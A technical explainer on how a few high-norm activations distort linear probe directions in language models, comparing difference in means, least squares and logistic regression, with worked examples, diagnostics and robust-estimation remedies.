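# Fitting linear probes when a few training examples have very large norms

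## Linear probes, concept directions and activations of unequal norm

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen neural network to predict some property of the input or output, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a request is harmful. The probe's weights form a vector in the same space as the activations, and much recent work treats this vector as the direction along which the network represents the property. A few training examples with unusually long activation vectors can turn the fitted direction substantially towards themselves, and accuracy on similar data may not reveal the shift. Statisticians have studied versions of this problem for decades and have developed remedies. It is less clear whether those remedies give a better direction inside a neural network, and how much they reduce accuracy, partly because few studies have directly tested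 the effect of long activation vectors.

### Activations, probes and three ways to fit them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called an activation, for each token at each layer. The norm of an activation is its Euclidean length. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Most probes on language models use activations from the residual stream.

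The method began with image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer and compared these probes to thermometers, which measure a temperature at many places without changing it. With two classes, a probe computes a score for an activation $x$,

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

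and predicts that the concept is present when the score is above zero. The weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training data: activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_i = +1$ (concept present) or $y_i = -1$ (absent). Three ways of choosing $w$ dominate the literature.

The simplest is the difference in means, $w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of the two classes. It needs no optimiser, though each mean does minimise a loss, the sum of squared distances from the examples to the mean of their own class:

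$$\sum_i \| x_i - \mu_{y_i} \|^2.$$

Least squares treats the labels as numbers to predict and minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

where the last term is a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small. Logistic regression minimises the cross-entropy loss,

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right),$$

usually with a ridge penalty as well.

Logistic loss and squared loss differ greatly for extreme scores. If a positive example has a score of 10, the probe classifies it correctly by a wide margin, and its logistic loss is about 0.00005. Its squared loss is 81, because the target score is 1 and squared loss penalises overshooting. If the score is −10, the logistic loss is about 10 and the squared loss is 121. Long activations are the most likely to produce such scores, because the score contains the product $w \cdot x$.

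The three fits can also disagree for reasons unrelated to norms. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) imagine a model that represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles. Logistic regression departs from the truth direction because tilting its weights away from the unrelated feature separates the classes better. The difference in means stays on the truth direction as long as the unrelated feature varies independently of truth. To classify new data from the same source, Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives linear discriminant analysis. Least squares without a ridge penalty gives the same direction when there are enough examples for that inverse to exist. The direction that classifies best can therefore differ from the direction that represents the concept.

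### From a weight vector to a concept direction

$w$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two predicted classes, and moving an activation along $w$ raises its score faster than moving it the same distance in any other direction. To obtain a concept direction, researchers discard the length of $w$ and keep $v = w / \|w\|$. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) do this for all three fits, then choose the sign of $v$ so that projections onto it correlate positively with the labels.

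One use of linear probes is monitoring language models. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, whereas having a second language model read every conversation may double it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on software for running probes on live models, stresses that probes have an advantage over text classifiers because they can raise a flag before the model has written anything.

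The other use is steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations while it runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, take unit-length vectors from their predictors and use them both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. Steering recipes differ in how many examples they use to compute the direction. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations of a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. With only one pair, there is no averaging to reduce the effect of either prompt's peculiarities on the direction.

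Norms also matter for steering. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, split each activation into its norm and its unit-length direction. They point out that adding the same vector turns activations by different angles, depending on their norm and their initial alignment with the vector. Because the typical norm varies with depth and architecture, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) expresses steering strength as a fraction of the typical norm at the layer being steered.

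### Where large norms come from

The best-documented source has a slightly confusing name. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, use "activation" for a single coordinate, and call a coordinate's value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In the terms used here, a massive activation is one enormous entry in an activation vector. Their measurements for three models give a sense of scale:

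| Model | Largest magnitude | Second largest | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | first token; first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | first token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

An activation in LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and only about a tenth of all coordinates exceed 0.6 in magnitude. As a rough comparison for an ordinary activation, a vector with 0.6 in every coordinate would have a norm of about 38. A vector containing the entry 2,622 has a norm of at least 2,622, about seventy times as large.

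Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the first token is so prone to very large activations. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, but the first token can attend only to itself, so attention reduces to the same fixed linear map for every prompt. That map pushes the vector towards a particular trigger direction, and one or two early feed-forward blocks strongly amplify whatever lies along it. In all seven models examined, more than 98% of the vocabulary produces the effect when placed first. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they are amplified in the same way. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the huge entries persist until late blocks add values of opposite sign and cancel them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*,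 trace the jump to a single layer and find that the resulting vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. If such vectors are more common in one class, their shared direction accumulates in the difference of the class means.

The same tokens are often attention sinks, meaning tokens to which many parts of the model assign a large share of attention regardless of the tokens' meaning. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block, the largest activation entry fell from 3,818 to 520 while attention sinks stayed about as frequent. A sink token is therefore worth checking for a large norm, but it may not have one. Massive activations also occur in newer designs. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, find them in 12 public models of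 up to 397 billion parameters that mix standard attention with substitutes that need less computation. The activations peak just before the standard attention layers.

Whether massive activations affect a probe depends on which token positions it uses. Marks and Tegmark use the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. In LLaMA2-13B, this position has no massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop in a text has them, so if a statement contains an earlier full stop, such as in an abbreviation, its final activation would probably differ quite a lot in norm from the others. Small changes in text preparation also matter. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the massive activation in Mistral-7B is at the first delimiter, unless the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, in which case it is at that token.

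Many probes combine, or pool, several positions into one vector. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares four common pooling methods: the mean over tokens, the maximum, the last token, and a weighted average. Mean pooling makes the norm depend on the length of the text. If the first token of a LLaMA2-7B input contributes an entry of 2,622, it adds about 131 to the average over a 20-token text and about 5 over a 500-token text. Short texts then become high-norm examples for reasons unrelated to the concept. Leaving the first position out of the pool removes most of this effect, although delimiters inside the text can still inflate the norm.

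Mixed datasets are another source of unequal norms. Su and colleagues report that the size of massive activations varies between prose, scientific writing, mathematics, code and multilingual text, even where their location in the network stays the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the norms of activation differences vary both within and between 36 datasets of model behaviours. A training set that combines several such sources may contain a small group of examples whose norms are all larger than those of the rest.

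### High-norm examples, outlier dimensions and wrong labels

If the training activations are arranged in a table with one row per example and one column per coordinate, a high-norm example is an unusual row, while an outlier dimension is a column with extreme values for most inputs. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) count a dimension as an outlier if its median value across 50,000 text samples falls in the top 1% of all magnitudes in the layer. They find between 4 and 36 such dimensions in the last layers of eight models. Because an outlier dimension increases the norm of nearly every row, it doesn't necessarily make any one example stand out. A massive activation is a single extreme cell, which makes its row a high-norm example when most other rows lack such a cell.

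Standardisation works on columns. It replaces each coordinate $x_{ij}$ by

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - m_j}{s_j},$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of column $j$ over the training set. An outlier dimension becomes a column like any other. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adopts the step because unequal variances can make the optimisation ill-conditioned and comparisons between layers less reliable, and notes that it cannot change whether a linear boundary separates the classes. Afterwards the weights refer to rescaled coordinates, and each one has to be divided by $s_j$ to give a direction in the model's own activation space.

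The effect of standardisation on an example with a large norm depends on how many of its coordinates are large. Suppose 1,000 examples have 4,096 coordinates centred near zero, and one example is ten times as large as the others in every coordinate. Standardisation divides all the rows by the same numbers, so that example stays about ten times as long as the rest. If its excess instead lies in just two coordinates, as with a massive activation, its norm falls to about 78, against a typical 64, because no standardised value among $n$ examples can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, here about 32. Standardisation makes the average squared norm equal to the number of non-constant coordinates, but it does not equalise the norms of individual examples.

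A high-norm example is also different from a mislabelled one. The norm depends only on the activation, so a high-norm example may be correctly labelled, and a mislabelled example may have an ordinary norm, in which case it usually does limited damage by itself. The two problems need different detectors. A norm threshold misses wrong labels on ordinary activations, and a search for large losses can miss a correctly labelled high-norm example because the probe has already been fitted closely to it. Experiments that flip labels without changing the activations therefore provide evidence about high-norm examples only by analogy.

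### Remedies and yardsticks

The remedies intervene at different points of the fit.

- Robust losses grow more slowly than the usual ones for examples with extreme errors, which limits how far such an example can move the weights.
- Trimming leaves the most extreme examples, by norm or by loss, out of the fit.
- Norm clipping shrinks activations longer than a threshold down to that threshold and leaves the others alone; row normalisation goes further and gives every activation the same norm.
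- Reweighting keeps every activation as it is but multiplies the loss of suspect examples by a smaller factor.
- Ensembles fit many probes on random resamples of the training data and average their directions or their scores.

Studies compare ways of fitting a probe on three measures. The first is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in the fit. Some studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC because it needs no threshold, and thresholds are not comparable across ways of fitting a probe.

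Directional stability measures how much the direction depends on the particular sample. Fit the probe on $B$ different samples of the training data, scale the weights to unit length to get $v_1, \dots, v_B$, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$S = \frac{2}{B(B-1)} \sum_{a<b} v_a \cdot v_b, \qquad v_a = \frac{w_a}{\|w_a\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that every sample gives the same direction. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines of around 0.016 in magnitude, so even a modest value can be far above chance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also uses the cosine, but to compare a logistic regression direction with a difference in means. A highly stable direction can still be wrong, because if the same few high-norm examples are in most of the samples, they can pull every fit the same way.

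Transfer is how well a direction fitted on one dataset classifies examples, or steers the model, on another. Marks and Tegmark argue for testing it because a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" might detect the close association between the two names instead of truth. Association and truth coincide in held-out statements of the same form, but inserting "not" makes the statements with closely associated names false.

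## How an example's norm becomes weight in the fit

In all three ways of fitting a probe, the weight vector is a sum of training activations, each multiplied by some number. Difference in means uses the same multiplier for every member of a class, so within a class, each example contributes in proportion to its norm. In least squares and logistic regression, the multiplier depends on how badly the probe fits the example and on where the other examples lie. It is sometimes so small that an activation with a large norm has almost no effect on the weights.

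### Difference in means

If class A has $n_A$ examples, each one adds $x_i / n_A$ to the class mean. Removing example $i$ changes the mean by

$$\mu_A - \mu_A^{(-i)} = \frac{x_i - \mu_A}{n_A - 1}.$$

The change is proportional to the example's distance from its class mean, which is nearly equal to the activation's norm when that norm is very large. The formula has no limit on the change and no error term, so the change is the same whether or not the probe already classifies the example correctly.

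Suppose the concept lies along the first of two coordinates. Class B has 100 examples that average (−2, 0). Class A has 99 examples that average (2, 0), plus one at (0, 300). The mean of class A is then (1.98, 3.0), and the difference in means is (3.98, 3.0). One example in 200 has moved this direction about 37 degrees off the true axis, to a cosine similarity of 0.80.

The effect on accuracy is much smaller. If the ordinary examples in each class follow a Gaussian distribution around the class average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the true axis separates new ordinary examples with an AUROC of 0.998, and the tilted direction reaches 0.988.

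A larger dataset reduces the tilt only if the long examples become rarer. With 1,000 examples per class and only one at (0, 300), the tilt falls to about 4 degrees. With ten examples at that point, the tilt is 37 degrees again. If those ten were equally long but pointed in unrelated directions, their effects would partly cancel, leaving a tilt of about 13 degrees. Massive activations are closer to the case with ten examples at one point, since they nearly all point the same way.

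### Least squares and leverage

For least squares, append a constant 1 to each activation so that $w$ includes the offset, and let $N = \sum_j x_j x_j^\top$. The fit solves $N w = \sum_j y_j x_j$. Writing the same equation without example $i$ and subtracting gives

$$w - w^{(-i)} = N^{-1} x_i \left( y_i - x_i \cdot w^{(-i)} \right).$$

The bracket is the error that the other examples' fit makes on example $i$. There is no need to refit to find it, because it equals the ordinary residual divided by $1 - h_i$, where

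$$h_i = x_i^\top N^{-1} x_i$$

is the example's leverage. Leverage depends on the activations alone and not on the labels. It lies between $1/n$ and 1, and it averages $p/n$ when the fit has $p$ weights including the offset. Victoria-Feser (2000), in *Robust Logistic Regression for Binomial Responses*, cites a common rule that treats anything above $2p/n$ as high.

In the worked example, the example at (0, 300) has a leverage of 0.998, against a threshold of 0.03. The least-squares direction is still only about half a degree off the true axis, because a weight of about 1/300 on the second coordinate is enough to reach the target score of 1. In the formula, $N$ contains the long example's own square, so $N^{-1} x_i$ shrinks as the example grows. High leverage means the fit will pass very close to the example's label, which may or may not require the direction to turn much.

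The direction of the fitted weights does have to change if the long example lies partly along the concept. If the example is moved to (300, 300), it is still correctly labelled and far on the correct side. But the other 199 examples put a weight of 0.4 on the first coordinate, which gives this example a score of about 120 against a target of 1. The fit lowers that score by making its weights almost perpendicular to the example. The resulting weights are (0.33, −0.33), about 45 degrees off the axis and turned away from the long example. Difference in means turns 23 degrees towards it.

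### Logistic regression: norm multiplied by error

Let $t_i$ be 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the probe assigns to the positive class. The gradient of the logistic loss on example $i$ is

$$g_i = (p_i - t_i)\, x_i.$$

The norm of an example's gradient is the size of its error multiplied by the example's norm. At zero weights every $p_i$ is one half, so an example of norm 10 has a gradient of norm 5, and an example of norm 300 has a gradient of norm 150. Once the probe gives the norm-300 example a score of 10 on the correct side, its error is about 0.00005 and its gradient norm is about 0.014. If the score is 10 on the wrong side, the gradient norm is almost 300.

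A longer activation also tends to get a more extreme score, so a correctly classified example can lose influence as its norm grows. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Infinite Variance* (2024) gives a case where the gradient of a large input $x$ is at most of order $|x| e^{-|x|}$. Gradients can still be extremely large in the paper's general logistic model, but at the true weights the largest ones are perpendicular to the weight vector. This is because a long activation along the concept direction gets a confident and almost always correct prediction, while a perpendicular one, such as the example at (0, 300), gets a predicted probability near one half.

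The gradient gives the force on the weights, and the curvature of the loss determines how far they move in response. With the ridge penalty $\lambda \|w\|^2$, the curvature matrix, or Hessian, is

$$H = \sum_j p_j (1 - p_j)\, x_j x_j^\top + 2\lambda I,$$

and the influence of example $i$ on the weights is approximately

$$w - w^{(-i)} \approx -H^{-1} g_i = (t_i - p_i)\, H^{-1} x_i.$$

The curvature an example adds to the loss grows with the square of its norm. At a predicted probability of one half, an example of norm 10 adds 25 along its own direction, and one of norm 300 adds 22,500. The longer example has 30 times the gradient but 900 times the curvature, so a small change in the weights is enough to fit it.

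*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives a more accurate influence formula for logistic regression. It subtracts the example's own curvature from $H$ before inverting it, which divides the influence by $1 - h_i$, with leverage now defined as $h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$. The correction matters most for extreme examples. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in linear regression the uncorrected formula is too small by the same factor, $1/(1-h_i)$, and can pick the wrong example as the most influential. For the example at (0, 300), the factor is about 450.

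For a concept direction $v = w/\|w\|$, only part of the change in weights counts. If the weights change by $\delta w$, the direction changes by approximately

$$\delta v \approx \frac{\delta w - (\delta w \cdot v)\, v}{\|w\|}.$$

The component of $\delta w$ along $v$ changes only the length of $w$. Because of the division by $\|w\|$, the same $\delta w$ turns the probe more when $\|w\|$ is small.

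*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) shows how the error term affects influence when norms barely vary. The paper derives the distribution of leave-one-out influence when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples, and checks it by simulating logistic regression in up to 4,000 dimensions. Average influence falls with distance from the decision boundary. At a given distance, most examples have little influence, and the few that have a lot are mainly those the probe misclassifies. Cui assumes Gaussian activations, whose norms in 4,000 dimensions differ by only a few per cent, so the result covers only the error factor of the product and applies to high-norm examples only by analogy. Victoria-Feser's analysis covers both factors, and finds that the influence function is bounded in the label, since the error cannot exceed 1, but unbounded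 in the activation.

The table shows all three fits, without a ridge penalty, on the worked example and two variants. The long example always has label A, and the angles are measured from the true axis.

| Position of the long example | Difference in means | Least squares | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 300) | 37° towards it | 0.5° towards it | about 0.4° towards it |
| (300, 300) | 23° towards it | 45° away from it | 0° |
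| (−500, 0) | 180° | 180° | 180° |

In the last row the example is far on the wrong side, as a mislabelled one might be, and it reverses all three directions. Logistic regression does well in the first two rows because it can fit the long example with almost no added loss, which isn't possible in the last row.

### Early stopping and heavy ridge penalties

The good behaviour of logistic regression in the first two rows depends on letting the fit converge. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that the first step of gradient descent from zero weights gives exactly the difference-in-means direction when the classes are of equal size. Every $p_i$ is one half at that point, so the step is proportional to

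$$\sum_i \left(t_i - \tfrac12\right) x_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{i \in A} x_i - \sum_{i \in B} x_i\right) = \frac{n_A}{2}\,(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

In the worked example, the 199 ordinary examples contribute 199 along the true axis and the long one contributes 150 at right angles to it, so the first step is 37 degrees off. If training continues in very small steps, the long example's score soon gets high enough that it stops contributing, while the ordinary examples keep adding to the first coordinate. By the time the long example's score reaches 5, the angle has fallen to about 3.5 degrees. Stopping early would preserve the long example's influence.

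A strong ridge penalty has the same effect. At the minimum of the penalised logistic loss,

$$2\lambda w = \sum_i (t_i - p_i)\, x_i.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, every $p_i$ returns to one half, and the right-hand side becomes the expression for the first gradient step. For least squares, $w$ approaches $\sum_i y_i x_i / \lambda$, which has the same direction when the classes are balanced. In the worked example, the penalised least-squares weights are approximately

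$$w_1 = \frac{398}{995 + \lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{300}{89{,}700 + \lambda}.$$

The large number in the second denominator is the curvature that the long example creates, and it keeps $w_2$ small. A large enough penalty makes this curvature negligible by comparison.

| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | Angle from the true axis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5° |
| 10,000 | 4.7° |
| 100,000 | 22° |
| 1,000,000 | 35° |
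| in the limit | 37° |

So neither early stopping nor a heavy ridge penalty protects a direction against large norms. Both are standard precautions against overfitting, and they work well on uniform Gaussian data. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) finds that, for balanced classes whose variance is spread fairly evenly over the dimensions, least squares improves steadily as the penalty rises, until it performs as well as the averaging estimator $\sum_i y_i x_i / n$. When one direction carries much more variance than the others, the error can start to rise again as the penalty grows, and in some settings no penalty is best. This evidence is indirect, because a dominant variance direction is closer to an outlier dimension than to a single example with a large norm.

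Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023) study unequal norms directly in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, though only in theory and simulation. In their model, each example has its own random variance, so some activations have much larger norms than others. For two balanced classes and squared loss, the best ridge penalty is infinite when the data are Gaussian but finite when the norms are heavy-tailed. The model's noise is equally strong in every direction, so in this model a lower test error also means a smaller angle between the probe and the true axis.

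The same paper suggests that long tails are not always harmful. Classifiers made fewer errors on heavy-tailed data than on Gaussian data with the same overall variance, because most heavy-tailed examples lie closer to their class centre and a few distant ones account for the variance. However, adding some examples from an infinite-variance distribution to ordinary Gaussian classes raised the error.

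Researchers often choose the penalty by how well the resulting probe performs. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) standardise the activations, then select the ridge penalty with the highest validation accuracy for each model, layer and concept. In the worked example, this would favour a small penalty, because the tilted direction is slightly less accurate on ordinary examples. But a small validation set could easily miss the difference.

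Difference in means is the most exposed to high-norm examples of the three fits in the first row of the earlier table, yet it often steers well. Im and Li compared it with a logistic direction on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, difference in means gave higher accuracy for all seven behaviours, with 90% against 80% for refusal. On open-ended answers, the logistic direction did better on three. Im and Li did not vary the norms, so their comparison doesn't show how a high-norm example affects either method.

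### Breakdown to zero

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make its estimate useless. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, prove that adding outliers to data whose classes overlap cannot send the weights of a logistic regression to infinity. Whatever the direction of the weights, some original example lies on the wrong side, and its loss grows with the size of the weights. Zero weights give a loss of only $\log 2$ per example, so very large weights can never minimize the total loss.

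The same comparison explains how outliers can shrink the weights towards zero. Croux and colleagues place two outliers with opposite labels at a distant point on each coordinate axis. Any weight vector that isn't close to zero then gives at least one example a loss greater than the total loss at zero weights, so the minimum moves towards zero. With $d$ coordinates, $2d$ such outliers are enough to make the weight vector arbitrarily short. An activation with 4,096 coordinates would therefore need at most 8,192 outliers.

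Even one distant example can seriously distort the fit if it is misclassified. Croux and colleagues added a single point to a medical dataset with 39 observations and two variables. The estimates hardly changed when the point was far away on the correct side, but when it was far away on the wrong side, the weights went to zero and the share of correct classifications fell close to 50%. They call an example that is both distant and misclassified a bad leverage point. In 1,000 simulated samples of 100 observations, adding 11 bad leverage points reduced the average weights from about 0.14 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

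These results directly concern high-norm examples, but they describe the length of the weight vector. Croux and colleagues note that the direction can never break down under their definition, because the set of unit vectors has no boundary. That guarantee is of little use for a concept direction, which can still reverse. In the worked example, a long example with label A at (−300, 0) reduces the logistic weight on the first coordinate from about 4 to about 0.002. The direction is still correct, and scaling to unit length hides the change. The weight reaches zero when the long example is at a distance of 398, and the direction reverses beyond that.

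The theorem also assumes that the classes overlap. But *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that all 148 concepts it tested were perfectly separable in the training data, and logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution when the classes are perfectly separable.

### Diagnostics

The easiest check is a histogram of activation norms for each class and layer, after any standardisation and pooling that the probe will use. For difference in means, dividing each norm by the class size gives the length of that example's contribution to its class mean, which is useful to compare with $\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|$. In the worked example, the large-norm example's contribution has length 3.0, and $\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|$ is about 5.0.

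Whether a histogram of norms counts as wide depends on the model and the token positions. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms varied much more in Gemma models than in Llama and Qwen models, and that pooling early attention-sink positions with later content positions greatly increased the variation across a prompt. A small second peak far to the right may come from examples at a different token position, which is worth checking first.

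Leverage depends on direction as well as norm, so an example of moderate norm can have high leverage if few others point the same way. However, the $2p/n$ rule fails for most probes. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 examples, the threshold is above 8, but leverage cannot exceed 1, and without a ridge penalty every example typically has a leverage of exactly 1. A usable version replaces $N$ with $N + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is the probe's actual ridge penalty, and ranks the examples instead of applying a fixed threshold.

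In logistic regression, a bad leverage point may have a low leverage score because the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is close to zero for any confident prediction, including a wrong one. The size of each example's gradient, $|p_i - t_i| \, \|x_i\|$, is a useful second measure because it is large when the probe is confidently wrong about a large-norm example. The length of $w$ before scaling is also worth recording, since a sudden drop may be the only sign that the fit has collapsed towards zero.

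Both leverage and influence can miss groups. Hu and colleagues show that if a dataset contains $c$ identical copies of an example with leverage $h$, removing all of them changes a linear regression by

$$\frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - c h}$$

times as much as removing one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.45 each, the factor is 11. Each copy makes the other look harmless, because the remaining one holds the fit in place. A cluster of similar high-norm examples, such as prompts that all contain the same massive activation, would behave in much the same way.

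Refitting the probe without the top 1% of examples by norm avoids this problem and works for any fit, provided that the cut removes the whole cluster. If the histogram shows that 3% of the examples are unusually long, the cut should be at 3%. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions should be reported alongside a baseline from refits that drop the same number of examples at random, because a direction fitted on few examples moves whenever any data are removed. In the worked example, dropping the two longest examples gives a cosine of about 0.80 with the original difference in means, while dropping two at random nearly always gives a value close to 1.

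A low cosine shows that the direction depends on a few long activations. It doesn't show which direction is better, because those examples may carry information about the concept. Victoria-Feser accepts diagnostics of this kind as a preliminary step but argues against simply deleting whatever they flag. Some examples lie at the threshold, two analysts may choose different thresholds, and repeated rounds of deletion can leave a much smaller sample.

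## Statistical theory of limiting one example's influence: robust losses, trimming and clipping

Instead of deleting whatever a diagnostic flags, a researcher can choose an estimator in which no single example pulls hard on the weights. Without a ridge penalty, least squares and logistic regression both settle where the pulls of all the examples cancel:

$$\sum_i a_i x_i = 0.$$

Here $a_i$ is the error on example $i$, which is the residual $y_i - w \cdot x_i - b$ in least squares and $t_i - p_i$ in logistic regression. Each example contributes a term of size $|a_i| \, \|x_i\|$ to the gradient with respect to $w$. A remedy can limit the error, the norm or their product, or it can leave the example out. We can compare these remedies on the worked example, which has 199 ordinary training examples, centred at (2, 0) for class A and (−2, 0) for class B, and one example with a very large norm and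 label A.

### Losses that limit the error

Huber's loss for a residual $r$ is quadratic near zero and linear further out:

$$\rho_c(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le c, \\ c|r| - \tfrac12 c^2 & \text{if } |r| > c. \end{cases}$$

Its slope never exceeds $c$, so an example pulls with a force of at most $c\,\|x_i\|$.

The price on clean data is a loss of efficiency, which is the variance of the least-squares weights divided by the variance of the robust ones. For Gaussian residuals with a standard deviation of 1, it equals

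$$\frac{(2\Phi(c) - 1)^2}{2\Phi(c) - 1 - 2c\,\varphi(c) + 2c^2(1 - \Phi(c))},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The usual choice, $c = 1.345$, gives 95%, which is like losing one example in twenty. Setting $c = 1$ gives 90%, and $c = 2$ gives 99%. In practice $c$ is multiplied by the spread of the residuals. The ordinary residuals in the worked example have a root mean square of about 0.45, so the threshold would be 0.6. The 95% figure is only a rough guide for a probe, because labels of ±1 do not produce Gaussian residuals.

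Huber's loss works well when the targets contain errors, but it gives little protection against long activations. If the long example is at (300, 300), least squares turns the direction 45 degrees away from it and leaves it with a residual of only −0.22. This is below the threshold $c$, so Huber's loss treats the example exactly as squared loss does, and the direction stays about 45 degrees off. Lowering $c$ doesn't help, because it also weakens the pull of the ordinary examples. If the long example is at (−500, 0), every residual at zero weights has magnitude 1. The ordinary examples pull with a total force of $398\min(1, c)$ and the long example pulls the other way with $500\min(1, c)$, so the direction reverses whatever the threshold. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) draws the same conclusion for this whole family of estimators, saying that they can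 fail totally when a single input is grossly wrong.

Tukey's bisquare loss completely removes the influence of any example with a large enough residual, because its slope is $r(1 - (r/c)^2)^2$ up to $c$ and zero beyond it. For 95% efficiency, $c$ is 4.685 standard deviations. But the loss is not convex, and with the long example at (300, 300) there are two stable solutions. If fitting starts from the least-squares solution, the long example has a small residual and keeps its influence. If fitting starts from a fit to the ordinary examples, the long example has a residual of about −119 and no influence.

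Logistic regression already limits the error to 1, so it behaves like Huber's loss for extreme scores. The Bianco-Yohai estimator limits the loss itself. If $d_i$ is the logistic loss of example $i$, it minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\rho(d_i) + G(p_i) + G(1 - p_i)\right], \qquad G(p) = \int_0^p \rho'(-\log u)\, du,$$

where $\rho$ increases but has an upper limit. The $G$ terms correct a bias that the limit would otherwise cause even on clean data. Croux and Haesbroeck (2003), in *Implementing the Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression*, chose a $\rho$ whose slope is $e^{-\sqrt{c}}$ for losses up to $c$ and $e^{-\sqrt{d}}$ for larger ones. According to Bianco, Boente and Chebi (2019), in *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*, this choice guarantees that the estimator exists whenever ordinary logistic regression has a finite solution.

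This multiplies each error by a factor $\nu(s_i)$ that depends on the score. With $c = 0.5$, the default in R Documentation's *Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression*, the factor falls from 0.43 at a score of zero to 0.04 at a score of 10 or −10. At the weights that fit the ordinary examples, the long example at (−500, 0) has a score of about −2,000 and almost no influence on the fit, so the correct direction is a solution.

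A large norm can still have unlimited influence in one case. If an activation is perpendicular to the weights, its score is zero however long it is, and its contribution to the gradient has size $0.22\,\|x_i\|$. This is why Croux and Haesbroeck found that the influence function remains unbounded. The result also depends on the starting point. At zero weights all examples have the same factor, so the first gradient step again follows the difference in means. The example at (−500, 0) has reversed that difference, and the fit then gets stuck in a nearby local minimum. The R software avoids this by starting from a logistic fit that gives distant examples less weight.

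Bianco and colleagues point out that an unbounded penalty, such as ridge, can dominate the fit when the loss is bounded. They also warn that ordinary cross-validation can choose a poor penalty even for a robust fit, because a few atypical held-out examples dominate the validation loss. They therefore use the same bounded loss and weights for validation as for training.

### Weights that fall with distance

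Mallows-type estimators multiply each example's pull by a weight $\omega(x_i)$ that depends only on the activation:

$$\sum_i \omega(x_i)\,(t_i - p_i)\, x_i = 0.$$

With $\omega(x) = \min(1, c/\|x\|)$, each example's contribution to the gradient has norm at most $c$. If the logistic model holds, the average error at any given activation is zero. It stays zero after weighting because the weight does not depend on the label, so the estimator needs no bias correction. Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll, in *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models*, find this conditional unbiasedness appealing because it does not depend on how the activations are distributed, and they look for the most efficient bounded-influence estimator that has it.

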